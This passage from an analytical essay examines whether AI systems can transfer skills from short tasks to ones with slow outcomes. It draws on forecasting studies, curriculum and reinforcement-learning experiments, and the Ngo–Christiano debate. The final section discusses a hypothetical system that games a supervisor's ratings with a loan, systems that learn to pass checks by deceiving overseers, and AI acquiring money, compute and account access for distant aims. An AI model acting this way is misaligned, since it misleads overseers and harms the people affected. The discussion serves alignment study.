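| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

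In their 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. They probably relied on knowledge of history and of what drives governments to build weapons, since a career is too short to make many 25-year forecasts and check the results. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it feels threatened, might reproduce much of the experts' judgment. This supports the idea that a learner can predict slow outcomes from knowledge of the past, without long practice on them.

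This support is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so a few good judgments account for much of the experts' success. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Border experts did no better than non-experts, and everyone's accuracy declined over longer periods. Markets for new products probably change much faster than the list of countries that might build nuclear weapons.

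Tetlock and colleagues consider the study's deepest weakness to be that history happens only once. They also asked about nuclear war, and none occurred between 1997 and 2022. If the risk had been 5% every year, the chance of 25 years without one would still have been 0.95²⁵, or 28%. We therefore can't tell from this outcome whether the forecasters who gave nuclear war a low probability judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

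## Transfer from short tasks to long ones

*Transfer* occurs when training on one kind of task leads to good performance on another. The nuclear experts in Tetlock's study could hardly have practised 25-year forecasts, yet they beat both simple rules. If an AI system could likewise learn to run a company from tasks that take hours, the developer would need real companies only to check the result.

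Ngo and Christiano disagreed about this in 2021. Ngo pointed out that people improve things mostly by deliberate design and by trial and error over days or weeks, while trial and error over a year is too slow to contribute much. He therefore expected developers to teach AI systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, then rely on transfer for tasks with slow feedback. He thought training might still include some long-term data, but doubted there would be enough to change a system's motivations much.

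Christiano considered how far such training generalizes to be an open empirical question. He expected a model trained to predict one day ahead to do badly at first over 10 or 100 days, then to improve greatly with moderate further training on those longer periods. On this view, transfer means a learner needs fewer slow episodes, but still some, and past records, such as his 10,000 one-year plans, might supply them.

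### One more order of magnitude

Christiano also argued from scale. If training works for everything between one second and one month, it has already covered about six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Extending it to two years would add only about one more:

log₁₀(1 month / 1 second) ≈ 6.4

log₁₀(2 years / 1 month) ≈ 1.4

The argument assumes a system that has already trained on month-long tasks, but the code-judging model described earlier had episodes of at most half an hour. Half an hour is 3.3 orders of magnitude longer than one second, and a firm's third anniversary is another 4.7 away, so more than half of the distance would remain. Five-hour episodes would leave 3.7 orders of magnitude and month-long episodes 1.6, but only 120 rounds of month-long episodes fit in ten years.

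Even with month-long training, the argument assumes that transfer across equal ratios of time is about equally hard. Ngo objected that a longer period often changes the task. Reducing reported crime over ten or a hundred minutes has very little in common with reducing it over a year or ten years. Increasing someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research.

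Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes is very different from making it over a year. But the 100-minute version is almost useless outside areas like day trading, so he expects developers to push towards longer periods. Useful tasks involve preparing for the future and gaining influence that can serve many purposes. He thinks tasks long enough to include these activities will resemble even longer ones.

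There is something to this reply, since a manager who can plan a good quarter probably has most of the skills to plan a good year. But how similar two periods are depends on which causes have time to act, and the ratio of their lengths is only a rough guide to that. Suppose a firm has 100 customers who each pay $100 a month under one-year contracts that allow price increases. It raises the price to $110 on the day the contracts begin. Revenue rises by $1,000 a month, and the change looks good after a day, a month and ten months. At the end of the year 30 customers leave, and revenue falls to 70 × $110 = $7,700 a month, which is $2,300 less than before the increase. After two years the firm has lost

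12 × $2,300 − 12 × $1,000 = $15,600

A system that had practised only on periods of up to a month would have seen price increases pay off every time, with no sign of the later reversal. It might still avoid the mistake because it had read that customers reconsider when contracts expire. In that case, it would have learned this fact from pretraining, and the six orders of magnitude of practice would have helped only in applying it.

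Ngo allowed that prediction may be an exception, because predicting is much the same task over any period. The argument from scale is probably strongest for prediction, although Tetlock's forecasters were less accurate when they predicted further ahead.

### Longer chains of steps

Researchers have tested transfer from short tasks to long ones mostly by adding steps. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on chains of school mathematics problems, in which the answer to each problem becomes a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy it determines the length of a letter. The model earned a reward only if its last answer was right. Training progressed from single problems to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 updates at each length.

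The table shows the percentage of chains the model solved. The three middle rows are comparisons that used as much computing power as the full curriculum.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| All lengths mixed at random | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
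| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Practice on single problems hardly helped with chains. The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it should have solved 0.828², or 68.5%, of the pairs. It solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues account for the gap with a second factor:

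sⱼ = p σⱼ sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the probability that the first j steps are all correct, p is the model's reliability on a single problem, and σⱼ is its reliability at whatever else chains require, such as keeping track of earlier answers. For pairs, the original model's results imply σ₂ = 0.351/0.828² ≈ 0.51. After the full curriculum, σ₂ is about 0.79. The long tasks needed an ability that the short ones never exercised, much as Ngo argued, and the model acquired it only when training included chains.

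Once training included short chains of problems, the ability carried over to longer ones. Training on chains of up to three problems raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. Motwani and colleagues also gave the models 128 attempts at each chain of six to eight problems, lengths none had trained on. The curriculum model solved many more of these than the original. They take this as evidence of new skills, whereas much of the gain in the sail problem experiment came from better formatting. The curriculum model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on the same school problems. Its score on a test of propositional logic doubled to 47.1%, though it did slightly worse at geometry.

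These increases in length are small, however. A chain of eight problems is 1.6 times as long as a chain of five, and the model already failed on almost 98% of the chains of eight. Going from one month to two years is a 24-fold increase, which would be like going from chains of five problems to chains of 120.

*h1* also includes a proof of why a curriculum helps. When only the last answer is rewarded, the useful signal in a batch of attempts is proportional to the share that succeed. If a model gets each step right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds at ten steps and one in a billion at thirty, so the batch has to grow exponentially with the number of steps. A curriculum makes the model reliable at each length before adding the next step, so the batch has to grow only in proportion to the length. But the model still has to train at every length, including the longest. With 200 updates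 each on firms lasting one month, six months, one year and three years, the curriculum would take 917 years, 600 of them in the final stage.

Motwani and colleagues found that a model trained on fewer long chains and more short ones did as well as one trained on equal numbers, provided it trained for longer. This is encouraging for anyone with few slow episodes and plenty of computing power. But the model could attempt the same long chains repeatedly, and a developer can't rerun a firm that way.

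Other results are less favourable to transfer. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small model that learned from worked examples to complete every four-step task in a test. The same model completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Training directly on the longer tasks largely solved the problem, but developers don't have that option when outcomes take three years.

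Longer tasks are often more complicated too, so failures on them may not be caused by length. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by building tasks that required the same rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. The extra length alone made training severely unstable. If a model chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step and a single mistake fails the task, it completes 35% of ten-step tasks but only 0.5% of fifty-step ones. In a group of 16 attempts at a fifty-step task, all 16 then fail 92% of the time, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. When an attempt fails at the last step, training also discourages the 49 correct actions before it.

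Kim and colleagues found two remedies that worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One lets the model combine several actions into a single decision, such as filling in three Sudoku cells at once. The other divides the task into subgoals. Models trained in these ways also did better on tasks longer than any in training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-written summary and so a weaker source, describes a model that trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells and could still solve some with 45. It also reports that the models had trouble with puzzles that required a solving technique they hadn't met in training. If that is accurate, the training transferred to tasks with more steps of the same kind but not to tasks that needed a new kind of step, which fits Ngo's objection.

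When outcomes are slow, it is hard to learn which subgoals lead to them. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) aim for systems that train on nearby goals and then reach distant ones. This seems feasible if the system can tell which nearby goals lie on the way. In Sudoku, a correctly filled block is always progress towards the solution. A company can set monthly targets and learn to meet them, but it takes years to find out which targets lead to survival.

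### Learning long tasks from old data

The experiments described so far used fresh attempts, which are easy to generate in Sudoku. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how well a system can learn long tasks from a fixed set of records, which is closer to the position of a developer with records of old firms. Their simulated robots had to rearrange eight cubes, solve a button puzzle in two sizes and walk a humanoid body through a giant maze. The largest datasets had a billion recorded steps each, about 1,000 times the usual number, and the researchers made sure the records covered what the tasks required.

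None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the cubes. More data often stopped helping while the robots were still far from reliable, and a network 35 times larger did not fix this. Episodes were plentiful here, so the obstacle was how the methods learned from them.

Park and colleagues blame much of the failure on temporal-difference learning, which updates each value estimate from the next one. If the later estimate is wrong, the earlier one inherits the error and adds its own. They isolated the effect with a lock of between 256 and 4,096 positions and two possible actions at each. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start (on the earlier lock it jammed the dial). One learner updated each estimate from the next position, the other from the position 64 steps later, using

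r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁶³r₆₃ + γ⁶⁴V(s₆₄)

The two learners looked about equally good by their own measure of error, the gap between successive predictions. But the one-step learner's predictions were much further from the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. This is because errors can add up across updates, and the one-step learner needs more updates to cover the same period. If every update added 0.1 percentage points of error to a firm's estimated chance of survival, daily updates could accumulate 100 points of error over 1,000 days, while updates that span 64 days would accumulate less than two.

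With the robots, too, only methods that shortened the chain helped substantially. The best, SHARSA, uses one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them. Only it made real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master them all. In his essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park writes that most such techniques only reduce the problem by a constant factor. He doubts that current methods of this type can handle tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

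This weakens the case for learning from early signals. Estimates that span six months accumulate less error than daily ones, but a developer working with new firms has to wait six months for each estimate. According to the essay, methods such as GRPO suffer much less from accumulating errors, which may be why they produced most of the well-known successes. But they need fresh attempts by the current policy, which are scarce when outcomes take three years. Park suggests learning a model of the environment and practising inside it, which again raises the question of how accurately a firm can be simulated.

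### Task lengths and the untested delay

All these experiments lengthen the work but keep the wait for the outcome short. A Sudoku with 45 empty cells takes more steps than one with 30, but the answer is available just as quickly. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines a long-horizon task by the number of steps it requires, and distinguishes this from how much text a model can attend to and how long a system keeps its memories. The wait for a result is different from all three. *KLong* (2026) comes a little closer to testing a long wait, because its developers trained an agent on very long programming and research tasks while gradually extending the time limit, but that limit still applies to the agent's own work and not to a wait for the outcome.

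METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction two months later, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

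METR's figures for task length doubled about every seven months from 2019, a rate that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also cites, and every 89 days from 2024 in the January figures. Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, or 8.6 doublings from 16 hours. Models would reach tasks of that length in about five years if the slower rate continued, and in about two if the faster one did.

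Such a model still wouldn't have shown that it can learn from three-year outcomes. METR's tasks are mostly technical, and a program can usually score the result as soon as the agent stops. The growth in task lengths may be partly due to transfer, but developers have also been training on longer tasks, and METR's figures don't show how much each contributed.

Length can also be a poor guide to what matters in a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the system.

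A direct test of transfer across delays would keep the task the same and vary only the wait. A developer could take a model trained only on old text, to avoid hindsight, train it to forecast questions that resolve within a month, and test it on similar questions that resolve after one year and after three. If its advantage over a simple rule held at the longer delays, that would be much better evidence of transfer than success on a longer Sudoku.

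The results from Spotify and the Californian job training provide indirect evidence on this question. In both cases, a method that relied only on the short-term result went wrong even though the number of steps had not increased. Methods that used older data to estimate how short-term and long-term results were connected did much better. A system with broad knowledge might infer such connections without the older data, but none of these experiments tests whether it can.

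### From one field to another

A more ambitious hope is that systems will transfer the ability to learn. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that a system that could quickly learn law, computer games and drug discovery would probably have mastered an underlying method of learning, Transformer reports. A lawyer's skills don't help much in a laboratory, but an efficient way of acquiring skills would help in both law and laboratory work. People show that such efficiency is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Davidson thinks a small sample of human-made tasks might be enough to verify that the method works in a new field.

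If training on short tasks transferred to long ones, the developer could use real firms to check the system instead of to train it. This matters for slow outcomes because training by current methods would take hundreds of rounds, while a check needs only one. If the system kept 90% of its firms alive and ordinary managers kept 50%, 17 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

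However, even a perfect method of learning can't supply facts that nobody has recorded, and it still needs to observe hundreds of firms to detect a small difference between plans from survival alone. Davidson's argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that learners need too many episodes, but it is weaker where the necessary facts haven't been recorded. Reed emphasizes this weakness, arguing that much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

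Human experience is ambiguous evidence for transfer from short tasks to long ones. People seem to become fairly good at long projects after only a few of them. But those who run them well have usually completed some of similar length, so their success may come more from learning efficiently from those few than from transfer from short tasks.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) provides some evidence of transfer between fields. It attributes the effect to a loop that office work and software engineering share, in which an agent compares the present state with its goal, acts, observes the result and adjusts. A complex task contains many such loops nested inside one another. Running a company has the same structure, but some of its loops take years to complete, while in office work and programming the agent usually sees the result of an action at once.

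AI systems can also transfer what they learn to a new field without transferring it to longer tasks. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of transfer separately, using models that look for the shortest route on a map. In one test the map is unfamiliar, and in the other the route is longer. A system that moves easily from law to medicine has shown the first kind of transfer, but it might still be poor at plans that take years.

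Patel doubts that transfer will go far enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he says the AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. If the bet succeeded completely, a system trained this way could have advised Lyndon Johnson better than his own judgment did in the 1948 Texas Senate race, or built SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002. Patel calls it an open question whether more spending on training environments would produce such a system.

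Patel's evidence against transfer from short tasks to long ones includes a remark by Amodei. Asked why models do worse with very long inputs, Amodei said that a model trained on short inputs may degrade when it has to work with long ones. Patel takes this to suggest that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily generalize to long ones, and asks how a system could then go from office tasks to building a business. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

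Amodei's remark fits the results with eight-step and sixteen-step tasks, but it probably adds little evidence about learning from slow outcomes, because he was talking about the amount of text in front of the model. A day of programming can produce more text than three years of monthly reports from a small firm, so a model could manage the first and fail at the second, or the reverse. Developers can also train on longer inputs without waiting for real-world outcomes.

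### Skills and goals

A system that becomes skilled at long tasks may still not pursue what people want from it. Suppose a supervisor rates a company-running system every week. One version tries to follow her instruction to keep the firm healthy, and another tries to do whatever she will rate highly. Both could be equally good at planning years ahead, and most weeks they behave identically. But the second has a reason to take out a loan that improves every weekly report until repayment is due.

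Ngo thought the first version more likely because a system sees the instructions during training but may not see the ratings, and early on it knows little about the rater. Following instructions is therefore more natural for it to learn. He also expected developers to have enough varied examples to convey what following instructions means, but thought they could never provide enough to convey a specific long-term aim such as reducing crime.

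Christiano replied that models already respond to quirks in how people rate them, and that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" fits the training data at least as well. He thought systems could plausibly generalize from short tasks to longer ones, but saw no reason to assume that they would also generalize from what people can measure to what they care about. He imagined a system trained on human judgments made after a week, whose developers check it after a year but care about the verdict after a century. Even in this favourable case, he saw a significant chance that the system would pass the one-year check and later go wrong. He put the chance that systems generalize as intended, if people really try, between 25% and 75%, depending on which side he was arguing.

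They also disagreed about how much slow checks would help. Ngo noted that feedback for training has to take little time and effort, but once a system is in use, thousands of researchers can spend years studying its effects. A system that never trained on their verdicts would have had little practice in deceiving them. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods that produce systems that pass those checks, which would gradually select for passing them. If a check takes three years, there are few opportunities for this selection to favor systems that fool it, and equally few for developers to find and correct such a system.

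Carlsmith considers how a system could acquire long-range aims. If a developer trains a model on short episodes and rewards behaviour that she expects to lead to good results later, the model may develop aims that concern the distant future, even though she has no data about it. The length of the episodes doesn't limit how far ahead those aims reach, because the reward depends on her prediction of what will happen rather than on the actual results.

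This method can fail if the model learns to satisfy the developer's short-term assessments instead of pursuing the long-term result. It can also fail if imprecise assessments give the model a slightly wrong long-term goal. For example, the developer might see that the model's decisions will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm they will do to other people by then. A reward given after three years could take that harm into account.

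An AI system can have aims about results three years away even if training can't use those results to correct it. Carlsmith points out that training on short episodes works against longer-range aims only when they reduce the model's reward within the episode, so it doesn't penalise an aim that leaves the model's behaviour there unchanged. Christiano notes that people, too, care about legacies that will outlast them.

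Such a system also wouldn't need good long-range judgment to have lasting effects. It might be poor at predicting how a policy will affect a city in ten years and still know that money, computing power and access to accounts are useful for almost any distant aim. It could learn from short tasks how to get them, because it can find out within hours whether it has succeeded.
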